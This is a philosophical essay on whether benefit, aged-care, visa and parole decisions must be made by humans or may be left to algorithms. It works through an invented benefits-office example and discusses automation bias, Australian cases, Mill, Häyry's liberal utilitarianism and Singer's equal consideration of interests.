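# Whether Decisions Must Be Made by Humans: Outcomes, Autonomy and the Identity of the Decider

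## Who decides when an algorithm is used

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide whether a claimant receives a benefit, how much home care an old person gets, which applicant gets a loan, and when a prisoner is released on parole. Some people think a human ought to make such decisions, however good the machine's results are. Others think it makes no moral difference who or what decides, as long as people fare well and keep control of their own lives. The dispute belongs to moral and political philosophy, though law and psychology bear on it. It does not depend on recent AI, since many of these systems apply fixed rules or statistical formulas.

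An invented case will serve as the running example. A benefits office receives 1,000 claims for a disability benefit, of which 300 are valid, meaning that the claimant meets the conditions. The office can have its caseworkers decide the claims or have a computer system decide them, with these results:

| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims granted | 270 | 282 |
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 30 | 18 |
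| Invalid claims wrongly granted | 20 | 12 |
| Invalid claims rejected | 680 | 688 |
| All errors | 50 | 30 |

The system makes 40 per cent fewer errors of each kind, so comparing it with the caseworkers does not require deciding how much worse it is to refuse a disabled person than to pay someone who does not qualify. If each wrongful rejection does harm *a* and each wrongful grant does harm *b*, the caseworkers' errors do total harm of 30*a* + 20*b* and the system's do 18*a* + 12*b*, which is less for any positive *a* and *b*. But these totals do not show which people are wrongly rejected. The 18 people the system wrongly rejects may all be among the 30 whom the caseworkers would have rejected, or some or all of them may be people whom a caseworker would have paid, and who lose by the change although claimants as a group gain.

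### The parties to a decision

The claimant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The *decider* is the person or system whose judgement settles the case. Here that is either a caseworker or the computer system, depending on the arrangement. The benefits office is the *deploying body*, the organisation that chooses the decider and acts on the decision. The *designer* builds the system and is often an outside contractor.

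People who talk about what "the algorithm" did can easily overlook who designed it and who chose to use it. As the legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, whenever an AI system makes decisions, some organisation has decided to use it for that task. That organisation rarely makes all the relevant choices itself, and the effects of a design choice may come to light only when the system is in use. The study gives the example of a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants, using the admission files of earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so, which meant that a rejection partly reflected the judgement of people who had never seen the applicant.

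So humans are always involved at some point in a machine decision, but once the office switches from caseworkers to the system, no human decides the individual claim.

### Advice, approval and full automation

In one intermediate arrangement, the system only advises the caseworker, who weighs its score alongside the medical file, much as a bank employee may consult a computer's credit assessment before deciding on a loan. In another, the system produces a finished result, which takes effect once a caseworker approves it. In a *solely automated decision*, the result takes effect without a human judging the individual case.

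The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies, describes a decision of this last kind in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025). Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia, had successfully appealed against the refusal of a protection visa, and the tribunal had sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs. A second division of the tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction over the application because the first division had already dealt with it. Someone entered this finding in the department's records without the reason for it. In October 2023 that entry automatically triggered the cancellation of the temporary visa he was living on. The cancellation was unlawful, and nobody had considered whether he should lose the visa. His employer suspended him, and his family went without its only income for more than two months.

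### When an official approves nearly every output

It is hardest to say who decided when an official has to approve the algorithm's results. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office reviews 1,000 of the system's results, 30 of which are wrong. If she catches every error and changes nothing else, she will approve 970. We should expect a high approval rate both from a careful official working with a good system and from an official who has stopped reading.

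These two officials differ in what each would have done had the output been wrong. The caseworker really decides only if she has enough time and information to form her own view and the authority to act on it, and uses them. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that people may not do so because computer recommendations can seem infallible and because officials can reduce their own responsibility by following them. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a computer's advice "automation bias". Because of this tendency, many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or only partly automated.

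Since November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level of older people in Support at Home, Australia's national home-care programme. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, an assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level, but has no authority to approve a level of ongoing home support different from the algorithm's result. Staff may depart from that result only to recommend another kind of care, such as end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. A difference of one level can be worth between about 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm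 is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

At a Senate hearing in 2026 the independent senator David Pocock asked the obvious question: if delegates are the decision makers and cannot change the result, what are they doing? Julia Atkinson, an official of the department, replied that the decision the assessor takes is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the information in it accurately represents the person, as reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*

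Her answer is coherent, but it describes a different decision from the one that matters to the older person. An assessor judges whether a man can dress himself or manage his medicines. The formula then sets the funding level from those judgements and does not use the assessor's free-text notes. By the definition above, the system decides the funding level, even though the law gives that role to an official. It is less clear whether this counts as a solely automated decision, since a human assessed the man but did not set the level.

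An official with full authority over a decision may still have less to decide than it seems. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur draws on experience of building software in government to argue that earlier steps fix the scope of the "final" decision. Benjosaur's example is a public consultation in which AI sorts thousands of responses into themes. Several sortings can be defensible, and the choice among them affects which policies later look reasonable to the minister. The benefits office could face the same problem. If the system condenses each medical file to half a page and leaves out a claimant's seizures at night, the caseworker who reads the summary is free to decide either way, but on an incomplete account of the claimant's condition. Naming someone to answer for the result does not solve this, because, as benjosaur remarks, a person can be happy to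 take the blame for decisions that they do not make.

### The ethical terms

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. These results include the number of errors, the distress that a curt letter causes, the delay before payment and the effect on public trust. A consequentialist can therefore favour human caseworkers, but must identify some result that is better because of them.

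*Utilitarianism*, made famous by Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, is the best-known form of consequentialism. Utilitarians hold that only well-being is good in itself, that everyone's well-being counts equally, and, in the standard version, that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total. In the benefits office, they would add up the hardship of wrongly rejected claimants, the cost of wrong payments to everyone else, and any other effects. Critics object that a total can hide who bears the loss. A claimant whom the system rejects but a caseworker would have paid may take little comfort in there being twelve fewer wrongful rejections overall.

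*Duty-based ethics*, also called deontology, holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would produce the best overall outcome. In Immanuel Kant's version, we must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. On this view, the office might owe each claimant honesty and a fair hearing, whatever the average result. Duty-based ethics does not automatically favour human deciders, nor does utilitarianism automatically favour machines. A duty to give a fair hearing requires a human decider only if a machine cannot give one, which would have to be argued separately.

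*Well-being* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure and freedom from suffering, in getting what one wants, or in having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not one wants them. A disability claim usually does not require choosing between these theories, because money for rent and care improves a life on any of them. The choice matters when a claimant simply wants a human to decide. If well-being is getting what one wants, a machine decision she never learns of might still leave her slightly worse off, but if it is pleasure, the decision cannot hurt her unless it changes something else she feels.

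*Autonomy* is a person's capacity and opportunity to govern their life by their own values. Deception and manipulation damage the capacity, while poverty can remove the opportunity. The benefits office affects both. The money may allow a disabled woman to live in her own flat rather than with relatives, and a false explanation would stop her from planning sensibly or correcting a mistake. An office that refuses an invalid claim openly and for true reasons may still have fully respected her autonomy.

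The decision subject's autonomy is distinct from the official's, which is a caseworker's freedom to use her own judgement and is usually called discretion. Automation reduces this discretion, and she may mind. But she is given it for the sake of claimants, and it does not always serve them. The Medical Republic reported that at the Australian hearing, the official Greg Pugh defended the algorithm on the ground that, under the old system, people with similar needs often got vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, for a system that runs without human intervention, as a thermostat does. This does not imply that the system has values to live by. A more autonomous machine may reduce the decision subject's autonomy, increase it or leave it unchanged.

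### The question

In public debate, people usually object to an algorithm's results and to its role as decider at the same time. In October 2026 the Ombudsman recommended that Australian delegates be allowed to replace a clinically inappropriate result, although the investigation had not tested whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes. A Senate committee then asked for a similar change. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, senators argued that the tools often underestimate what people need, a problem that a better algorithm might fix. The opposition's Anne Ruston took the report to confirm that algorithms should never have the final say over an older person's care, an objection that would apply however much the algorithm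 improved.

Legislators elsewhere are also deciding when algorithms can be used. New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 that allows more benefit decisions to be automated where no discretion is needed (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). A 2026 Australian disability-insurance bill would go further and let computer systems make decisions that involve discretion (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

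Suppose the system had no advantage over the caseworkers, and both would reach the same result on each of the 1,000 claims, wrongly rejecting the same 18 people and wrongly paying the same 12. Claimants would wait equally long either way, get equally full and truthful reasons, and be able to correct errors and appeal on the same terms. The only difference would be whether the caseworkers or the system decided the claims. Would anything be morally lost if the system decided?

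The "treatment of the subject" includes honesty, attention to relevant facts and a real chance to object. It cannot include being judged by a human, because then no machine could ever treat a claimant equally, and the definition alone would decide whether humans must make decisions.

Someone who answers yes still has to say how large the loss is. On the original figures, keeping the caseworkers leaves twelve more disabled people without money they are entitled to. Someone who answers no can still prefer the caseworkers to a system that makes more mistakes, or to one that doesn't let claimants find out why they were refused.

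## The principle of conditional agential relevance

According to the *principle of conditional agential relevance*, who decides matters morally only if it affects whether the decision meets a standard of well-being and autonomy. "Agential" means relating to the agent, here the decider. The principle is one way to state the general view behind the thought that nothing would be lost if the system decided all 1,000 claims exactly as the caseworkers would have. Its name and wording are a reconstruction of a position that often stays implicit in arguments about automation, and should not be attributed to any particular philosopher.

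The standard in question is the *liberal-utilitarian standard*, the test that a decision promotes people's well-being while respecting their autonomy. Put more formally, the principle is:

> If two deciders both meet the liberal-utilitarian standard, the difference between them gives no moral reason to prefer either.

Let M(x) mean that decider x meets the standard in some class of cases, and let R(x, y) mean that the difference between x and y is a moral reason to have x decide rather than y. Then, for any two deciders:

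> If M(x) and M(y), then not R(x, y) and not R(y, x).

A decider here includes the arrangements around it, such as letters explaining refusals, waiting times and appeal rules, because the same software can respect claimants' autonomy in one office but not in another. Under the principle, preferring the system because it is modern is no more morally justified than preferring the caseworkers because they are human.

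The formal version applies only when both deciders meet the standard. Suppose the standard allows a decider to reject at most 10 per cent of valid claims, and the office has to choose between one that rejects 11 per cent and one that rejects 60 per cent. Both fail, so the choice does not affect whether the decision meets the standard. Read literally, the looser statement at the start of this section would then imply that the choice does not matter, which nobody who cares about well-being could accept. The formal version does not imply this, and its supporters can add that when both deciders fail, the less bad one is better.

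The decider's identity has *derivative relevance* if it matters because of its effects on something else. For example, a caseworker may notice that a claimant has misunderstood a question, while a computer may answer in a day rather than a month. The decider's identity would have *intrinsic relevance* if it mattered even when every effect was equal. The principle is "conditional" because it denies intrinsic relevance and accepts derivative relevance only when the effects are on well-being or autonomy.

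We can tell which kind of reason someone is giving by imagining a machine that had the same effects as the human and checking whether the reason still applies. "Caseworkers explain refusals better" would no longer favor a human if the machine explained them equally well. "A person should be judged by a person" would still apply, so the principle rules it out. Derivative reasons can still be strong, and someone could accept the principle yet oppose every automated benefit system now in use, on the ground that each makes people worse off or less able to run their own lives.

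### Two readings of the standard

The principle's requirements for the benefits office depend on what counts as meeting the standard. On a *threshold reading*, a decider has to be good enough. Suppose again that a decider may wrongly reject at most 10 per cent of valid claims, and that claimants get honest reasons and can appeal whether the caseworkers or the system decides. The caseworkers wrongly reject 30 of the 300 valid claims, exactly 10 per cent, and the system rejects 18, or 6 per cent. Both pass, so either may decide.

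The caseworkers barely pass. With one more mistake, they would have rejected 10.3 per cent, and the office would have had to use the system. If their long-run error rate is 10 per cent and their errors are independent, chance alone would put them over the limit in somewhat under half of all years. It therefore makes more sense to apply the limit to the error rate the office can reasonably expect than to a single year's count.

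A more serious difficulty is that if either may decide, the office may keep the caseworkers, and twelve more disabled people will go without money they are entitled to. A supporter of the threshold can reply that it settles only what the office is permitted to do, and that twelve fewer wrongful rejections are still a reason to choose the system, though not a duty. But then the formal statement is too strong, because a difference between two deciders that both meet the threshold does give a moral reason. The statement would have to say that a difference in *identity* gives no such reason.

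On a *comparative reading*, a decider meets the standard only if no available alternative that respects autonomy does more for well-being. On the original figures, the system does less harm however one weights the two kinds of error, so the caseworkers fail the standard and the system must decide. Two deciders can both meet the standard only if they do equally well, as when both reach the same result on every claim.

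This reading fits better with a concern for well-being, since its defenders need not explain why twelve people's hardship is too small to matter. It is also more demanding. If a slightly better system went on sale every spring, the office would seem bound to buy it each time, although the expense and confusion of switching also affect well-being and would often cancel a small gain. The comparative reading also means that the principle directly covers fewer cases, since exact ties are rare. The principle still matters in other cases, because a consideration that cannot break a tie is unlikely to outweigh a real loss. Someone who accepts it can hardly claim that the caseworkers' humanity makes up for the twelve extra rejections.

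Now suppose that claimants can appeal against a caseworker's refusal but not against the system's. If half of the 30 people whom the caseworkers wrongly rejected appeal and win, 15 remain without their benefit, or 5 per cent of valid claimants. All 18 people whom the system wrongly rejected remain without theirs, so the system leaves more valid claimants without their benefit even though it made fewer mistakes.

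Losing the chance to appeal also matters apart from these numbers. A claimant who cannot challenge a refusal has less control over a decision that may determine where she lives and who looks after her. If respect for autonomy includes a real chance to contest such a decision, the system now fails the standard on either reading and the caseworkers must decide, even though 6 per cent is still below the limit.

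The reason to prefer caseworkers is that claimants can appeal against their decisions, not that caseworkers are human. If the office let claimants appeal against the system too, with the same rate of success, only nine would still be without their benefit, and each reading would give the same answer as before. If the office instead allowed appeals only against the system, the same argument would favour the system.

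### How it differs from similar views

The principle differs from *outcome-maximising*, the view that whoever produces the best total outcome should decide. An outcome-maximiser values the appeal only for its effects. Suppose that only five of the caseworkers' 30 wrongly rejected claimants won their appeals. The caseworkers would then leave 25 people without their benefit, and the system would leave 18. The outcome-maximiser would choose the system unless the missing appeal did enough other harm. If the principle requires respect for autonomy, it would still favour the caseworkers.

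A cruder view is that the more accurate decision-maker must decide. The system makes 30 errors to the caseworkers' 50, so on this view it must decide, and the appeals and a letter that a claimant cannot understand are irrelevant. The opposite extreme is the view that humans must always decide. Its supporters would keep the caseworkers even if the system made the same decisions, and presumably even if it made no errors.

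| View | Same results, same treatment | System makes fewer errors, appeals against both | System makes fewer errors, no appeal against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle, threshold reading | Either | Either | Caseworkers |
| Principle, comparative reading | Either | System | Caseworkers |
| Outcome-maximising | Either | System | Depends on the total |
| Better performer must decide | Either | System | System |
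| Humans must always decide | Caseworkers | Caseworkers | Caseworkers |

The principle conflicts with the demand for human deciders only in the first two columns. In the third, the two support the same conclusion for different reasons, which may be why people who hold these views often take the same side in public disputes.

### Liberal utilitarianism

The standard combines the utilitarian concern for well-being with the liberal idea that people should run their own lives, even if others could run them better. These two ideas do not obviously belong together. Mill's version of the utilitarian concern is the principle of utility, which holds that an act is right to the extent that it tends to increase happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes this principle as the centrepiece of his ethics.

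Mill defended both in *On Liberty* (1859). His liberty principle is that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. We may reason with people, persuade them or beg them for their own physical or moral good, but not force them. Mill applied this to public opinion as well as the law, because he thought a disapproving majority could oppress people more thoroughly than many governments do. So the liberty principle limits what may be done to a person, regardless of who does it. For example, neither a doctor nor a hospital program may impose treatment on a competent adult who refuses it, even if the program reliably picks the best treatment.

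Refusing someone a benefit is not the same as forcing them to do something, so the liberty principle applies only indirectly to the benefits office. It applies more directly to parole, where the state holds a person by force and has to show that they are a danger to others. Mill also restricted the principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". This excluded children and also whole societies that he called backward, for which he accepted despotism as long as it aimed at their improvement. Few readers today would accept the second exclusion, which shows that a decider can claim to respect autonomy while denying that the people it makes decisions about have any.

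The liberty principle seems to conflict with utilitarianism. If forcing someone to stop drinking would make them happier and harm nobody, the principle of utility seems to favour force, but the liberty principle forbids it. In *Mill*, a survey of the scholarship, Gray (1979) contrasts a traditional view that Mill's thought is incoherent with a revisionist view that it is coherent. Mill wrote that he made no use of abstract rights and treated utility as the final test, but he meant utility "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of the book, he counted the free development of individuality among the "leading essentials of well-being". If autonomy is itself a large part of well-being, forcing people for their own good will rarely make their lives go better. It might still do so sometimes,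 and a standard with a separate requirement of autonomy covers those cases.

The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry, in *Just Better Utilitarianism* (2020), restated a theory that he had worked out in the 1990s and called liberal utilitarianism. It measures well-being by the satisfaction of needs and rests on six principles, which in shortened form are:

1. An act or policy is right if and only if it can reasonably be expected to satisfy needs at least as well as any available alternative.
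2. Less basic needs count only when the choice makes no difference to more basic ones.
3. The most basic needs of a person or group count only if satisfying them does not frustrate needs of others at the same level.
4. Needs are more basic if they have a conceptual link to necessary ends such as survival, health, well-being and happiness, and less basic if they are linked only to ends that people merely happen to have.
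5. A being's needs count only if it can in some way anticipate, sense or perceive the loss when they are frustrated.
6. Need satisfaction that autonomous people have freely and knowingly chosen is preferable to need satisfaction of the same people that they have not chosen.

The first of these is comparative, so a follower of Häyry would not be content with a benefits office that was merely good enough. The second makes the theory very different from one that simply adds up pleasures. Suppose an automated system saved each of a million taxpayers a dollar but wrongly refused one more disabled person the money for her rent. In an ordinary utilitarian calculation, enough small savings could outweigh her loss, but in liberal utilitarianism they cannot, because her need is more basic than theirs. Häyry's own example is that people in rich countries should wait a month for a new smartphone if the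 money would protect millions of people in Africa from river blindness.

The sixth principle gives autonomy a smaller role than Mill did. It ranks ways of satisfying one person's needs but does not give that person a veto. Häyry reports an analysis by Floris Tomasini of people who want a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg. Tomasini concluded that the theory might allow the removal of one leg but not of both, because having at least one leg is a more basic need than correcting one's identity. Mill's liberty principle, by contrast, would not let society stop a competent adult and a willing surgeon merely for the patient's own good. A decider that refused the second amputation could therefore meet the standard under Häyry's account of autonomy but not under Mill's.

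The sixth principle can also favor a human decision in the benefits office, which supporters of automation may not expect. Suppose the office lets each claimant choose between a caseworker and the system, and one claimant, who knows how both perform, chooses the caseworker. Both would grant her claim and satisfy her needs equally well, but only the caseworker's decision would come about in the way she chose, so it seems preferable. This is compatible with the principle of conditional agential relevance, since the decider's identity matters here only because of her choice, and would matter just as much if she had chosen the system.

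Häyry's theory is not a standard position in moral philosophy. *Anent the theoretical justification of a sex doula program*, which applies the theory to a welfare service, notes that it has received less attention than the capabilities approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. One can hold the principle of conditional agential relevance without accepting all six of Häyry's principles. But anyone who combines well-being and autonomy in one standard has to say what happens when one person's well-being conflicts with another's, and Häyry is unusually explicit about this.

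### When basic needs conflict

Häyry built the theory to avoid some famous counterexamples to utilitarianism. In one, which he takes from H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can prevent deadly riots only by executing an innocent man. If we add up lives, it seems the sheriff should execute him. Häyry denies that needs are quantities we can sum across people. His theory does not settle conflicts between the more basic needs of different people or groups, or whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.

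Häyry concedes that conflicts liberal utilitarianism cannot settle are common, even when lives are at stake. If a local authority builds its best health station in the north of its area, people in the south may die for want of good emergency care, but the theory cannot determine where the station should go. Häyry regards admitting this as honesty about the limits of ethical theory. Critics may feel that a theory that gives no answer when lives are at stake has left out the most important part.

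The running example may contain the same kind of conflict. If a caseworker would have paid ten of the 18 people whom the system wrongly rejects, then, leaving aside the invalid claims, 22 claimants gain from the switch and ten lose. An ordinary utilitarian subtracts ten from 22 and chooses the system. But money for rent and care serves a basic need, and someone who refuses to add such needs together cannot do the subtraction, so the comparative reading no longer implies that the system must decide.

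A defender could reply that the office has to choose before it knows who will lose. At that point each person with a valid claim faces a 10 per cent chance of wrongful rejection by the caseworkers and a 6 per cent chance by the system, so the switch is in everyone's interest. Häyry's insistence on foreseeable rather than actual consequences supports this reply. But the reply works only while nobody can tell which claimants the system is more likely to reject wrongly. If the office knows that the system does badly with people whose symptoms come and go, such as those with epilepsy, these claimants are in the same position as the people in the south who live too far from the health station.

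The system makes eight fewer payments on invalid claims, but this may not be an advantage under the theory, which counts needs and not legal entitlements. A claimant who narrowly misses the conditions for the benefit may need the rent money as badly as one who narrowly meets them.

In other cases the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that two patients will die without a transplant and there is one organ. A surgeon would give it to the first patient and an allocation program to the second. Either choice satisfies one person's need to survive and frustrates another's. The standard provides no reason to prefer either patient, so we cannot conclude from it that the surgeon or the program meets it. The principle applies only if two deciders both meet the standard. Since that condition is not fulfilled here, the principle implies neither that a human should decide nor that the decider's identity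 is irrelevant.

If the standard favours neither patient, it does not follow that the two choices are equal, so we cannot treat the case as a tie in which both deciders pass. When two options are equal, a small improvement to one of them makes it better. Suppose we learn that the first patient could also take up the piano again. In Häyry's theory this changes nothing, because less basic needs do not count once survival is at stake. Since the choice is as unsettled as before, the two options were not equal.

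Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* questions whether there is, in general, an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. If there is none, we cannot choose between the surgeon and the program by asking which is more often right. Häyry would use what he calls applied ethics, in which we propose a solution, check that it is consistent and conceptually coherent, and then test it against real and imagined cases to see whether we can accept it intuitively and emotionally. He admits that it is unclear who "we" are.

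Any rule can enter this process as a hypothesis, including the rule that a human being should make choices between lives. Extending the principle, so that the decider's identity matters only if it affects whether the decision meets whatever standard settles the case, would not exclude that rule. The standard might itself require that a human decide, and the extended principle would then permit this requirement. The principle has content only because its standard is limited to well-being and autonomy, and because of that limit it does not address some of the gravest decisions that anyone proposes to automate.

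### Whose interests count

A standard of people's well-being also needs an account of which beings it covers. Räsänen (2021), in *Liberal Utilitarianism*, a sympathetic reply to Häyry, argues that this question comes before the choice between moral theories. He imagines a billionaire who gives a state a million dollars to save as many lives as possible. The state can easily choose between a rural ambulance helicopter that saves one life a year and ten city ambulances that save a hundred. Then he adds a third option, a campaign against abortion that would save a thousand embryos and foetuses. The campaign is by far the best option if embryos and foetuses belong to the moral community, and not a serious candidate otherwise. Liberal utilitarianism cannot guide the state until someone has settled whether they belong.

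Häyry's fifth principle partly answers this by counting only beings that can somehow perceive a loss. Räsänen replies that this leaves hard cases open. For instance, researchers disagree about when a foetus can feel pain, and some people think that ending a life can be wrong even if the one who dies feels nothing. Räsänen also lists illegal immigrants, recipients of foreign aid, people with severe mental disabilities, and animals as disputed cases.

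How this dispute is resolved can determine whether two deciders both meet the standard. Räsänen mentions the debate during the COVID-19 pandemic about whether ventilators should go to extremely premature babies or to adults, who in some cases had a better chance of survival. Suppose a doctor would give the last ventilator to the adult and a hospital's program would give it to the baby. If babies that young do not yet count, the program fails the standard because it lets a patient die for no reason. If they do count, two basic needs conflict, and the standard does not settle whether either decider meets it.

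Räsänen raises a related problem about people who do not exist yet. Häyry had added a rule that the imagined needs of beings who will never exist do not count, to avoid a duty to have as many children as possible. Räsänen describes a couple who will have a child with a lifelong painful illness if they conceive now and a different, healthy child if they wait a month. If they go ahead, the healthy child never exists, so its needs do not count under the rule and it is hard to say why they should have waited. He suggests counting such needs once people have decided to have a child. Häyry's rule would make it hard to fault a fertility adviser who told the couple to go ahead, while Räsänen's version would give a clear reason to prefer an adviser who told them to wait.

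The claimants in the benefits office clearly count, but it is an open question who else does. When the Australian government's computer cancelled Mr D's visa, his family lost its only income, so a standard that covered only the applicant would have missed much of the harm. If the office replaces its caseworkers with the system, their lost wages are also a loss of well-being, and so a reason to keep human deciders regardless of how well they decide. The principle allows for that reason, since it depends on an effect. But if a caseworker would lose her home along with her job, her basic needs conflict with those of the claimants whom the system would have paid, and on Häyry's account the standard again does not settle the matter.

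## Arguments that the decider's identity does not matter

The benefits office replaces deciders all the time. When a caseworker retires, her files go to a colleague, and claimants can hardly complain that somebody else decided their claims if the colleague is just as competent. The *substitution argument* extends this thought to machines:

1. The office may replace one caseworker with another who reaches the same results and treats claimants equally well.
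2. If it may make one replacement, it may make any other that does not differ from the first in a morally relevant way.
3. Replacing the caseworker with a system that also reaches the same results and treats claimants equally well does not differ in a morally relevant way.
4. Therefore, the office may replace the caseworker with the system.

Few people would deny that competent caseworkers can stand in for one another, and the second premise is only that like cases should be treated alike. Critics of the conclusion will probably reply that a system and a caseworker are not like cases. They then have to name a difference that matters. Pointing out that the system isn't human is not enough, because the dispute is over whether that matters.

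According to *What we owe to decision-subjects*, officials who rely on a system whose workings they cannot follow are less able to give due consideration to the people they decide about. But we often accept the judgement of human experts who cannot fully explain it either, which the paper calls the "double standard problem" and tries to avoid. The proposed distinction is between deciders that can give reasons and those that cannot, so a simple points formula might pass where a caseworker who relies on intuition to detect fraud might not.

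Legal authority is another possible difference between a caseworker and an automated system. Caseworkers can take over each other's files partly because the law gives all of them the power to decide claims. A retired nurse has no such power, even if she would get every claim right. But a legislature can authorise a system too, as New Zealand's did in 2026 for more of its benefit decisions.

A less obvious difference appears only when the office replaces many caseworkers. As The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out, a liberal state depends on officials with different perspectives who can resist from within. Suppose a minister unlawfully orders the office to reject every claim from one region. Hundreds of caseworkers would have to comply, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. If a system decides the claims, the minister may need only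 one programmer to comply. Replacing a single caseworker barely weakens this safeguard, but replacing all of them could destroy it, and comparing the two deciders claim by claim would not reveal the loss. This reason for keeping human deciders is still derivative, since it would no longer apply if independent inspectors could stop the order just as reliably.

All three differences could favour a machine over some humans. To defeat the argument outright, a critic needs a difference that no machine could ever make up for. The most likely candidates are that the decider is a fellow human and that the decider can bear the blame.

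### Equal consideration of interests

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that we must give equal weight to the like interests of everyone whom our actions affect. We can build a second argument on this principle:

1. A decision should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone affected.
2. A claimant has the same interests whether a caseworker or a system decides her claim.
3. No one's interests weigh more because the decider is human.
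4. Therefore, if the caseworker and the system satisfy everyone's interests equally, neither is preferable.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it seems. A claimant may want a human to decide. She has this wish whoever decides, so the second premise remains true, but only the caseworker can satisfy the wish. Singer long defended *preference utilitarianism*, which assesses acts by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and a preference utilitarian must give her wish some weight. Equal consideration therefore rules out giving the caseworker extra credit simply for being human, but it still lets us give claimants what they want.

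Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, applies Singer's principle to parole algorithms, which compare a prisoner with past offenders to estimate how likely he is to commit another crime if released. Bracanović imagines that Mr Blue, imprisoned for armed robbery, is denied parole on an algorithm's recommendation, and that his lawyers use Singer's principle to challenge the decision.

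They begin by arguing that more years in prison will certainly harm Mr Blue, whereas he might do no harm if released. Bracanović replies that consequentialists must consider probabilities, and that the algorithms will be at least as accurate as judges and parole boards and will save them time. He assumes the accuracy that a critic would dispute. He also cites the guidelines that American federal courts adopted in the late 1980s, which included a table of 258 sentencing ranges, one for each combination of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. He reasons that if a paper table improved on unaided judges, a machine-learning system must improve on them even more. But a prisoner can look up his own sentencing range in a paper table, an advantage that a more complex system may lack.

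The lawyers also complain that Mr Blue deserves an assessment of himself and not of people who resemble him. An air force that wants to know a pilot's weight should weigh him rather than estimate it from his height and muscle mass. Bracanović answers that risk is different. To find out whether the pilot is likely to develop some illness in the next ten years, the air force has to compare him with similar people. Guilt is like weight, because a court must establish it from the facts of the particular case. Bracanović gives the example of identical twins whom police suspected of a jewel robbery in Berlin in 2009. DNA from the scene matched both, and they went free because nobody could show which of them had been there. If a court had convicted them, it could still have used statistics to estimate their risk of reoffending.

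This is Bracanović's best reply, because it applies equally to human deciders. A parole board member who expects a first offender with a stable family to stay out of trouble is also generalising from other people. The reply also answers the lawyers' claim that the algorithm puts Mr Blue into irrelevant groups. Whether he has abused drugs does not affect how much his suffering matters, but it may help predict what he will do.

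Another of Bracanović's replies fits Singer's view badly. He suggests that a conviction for a serious crime may reduce the weight of the offender's interests, and compares this with Singer's example of two earthquake victims, where the one in agony should get both available shots of morphine. The second victim gets none because her pain is milder, but having robbed someone does not weaken Mr Blue's wish to leave prison. Singer's scales, in the words Bracanović quotes, "take no account of whose interests they are weighing", so the conviction itself should not reduce the weight of Mr Blue's interest, though other people's interest in safety may outweigh it.

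Bracanović argues that hidden bias is easier to test for and correct in an algorithm than in a judge. He still wants outside validation, checks on how the algorithm performs for different groups, expert oversight and a right to appeal. He also stresses that these algorithms support judges and do not replace them, so someone who insists on human deciders could accept his conclusion. His replies show that Mr Blue has no special complaint about statistics, but they do not show that it would be acceptable for an algorithm alone to decide his case.

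### The cost of insisting on a human

The third argument concerns cases in which the human decider is worse:

1. If the office keeps a worse decider, some people will be worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. The office needs a reason weighty enough to justify this harm.
3. The mere fact that the decider is human is not weighty enough.
4. Therefore, the office may not keep a worse decider merely because the decider is human.

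If the office ran the system alongside the caseworkers for a year, it could list the disabled people whom the caseworkers refused and the system would have paid. It would be hard to tell a woman on that list that she must go without rent money so that a human can decide her claim.

However, there may be a second list of people whom the caseworkers would have paid and the system would refuse. If so, pointing to identifiable victims is not enough, and a defender of the argument has to rely on how many people are on each list or on the lower risk each claimant faces beforehand.

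The third premise also needs a closer look. Suppose that a human decision is worth some amount *h* to the average claimant, apart from its result. With 1,000 claims, twelve extra wrongful rejections and eight extra wrongful grants, keeping the caseworkers does more good than harm only if

> 1,000*h* > 12*a* + 8*b*,

where *a* and *b* are again the harms of a wrongful rejection and a wrongful grant. If a wrongful rejection does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 dollars and a wrongful grant does none, *h* would have to be more than 120 dollars. Some claimants might well value a human decision that highly. Häyry would not accept the calculation, because in his theory a less basic need cannot outweigh anyone's need for rent money.

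So the argument limits how much value a human decision can have in such cases, but it doesn't show that the value is zero. The limit shrinks as the difference in performance shrinks, and when both deciders do equally well, any value at all would be enough to favour the caseworkers. The argument therefore gives strong practical reasons against keeping a much worse human decider, but it cannot establish the principle of conditional agential relevance, which applies when both deciders meet the standard.

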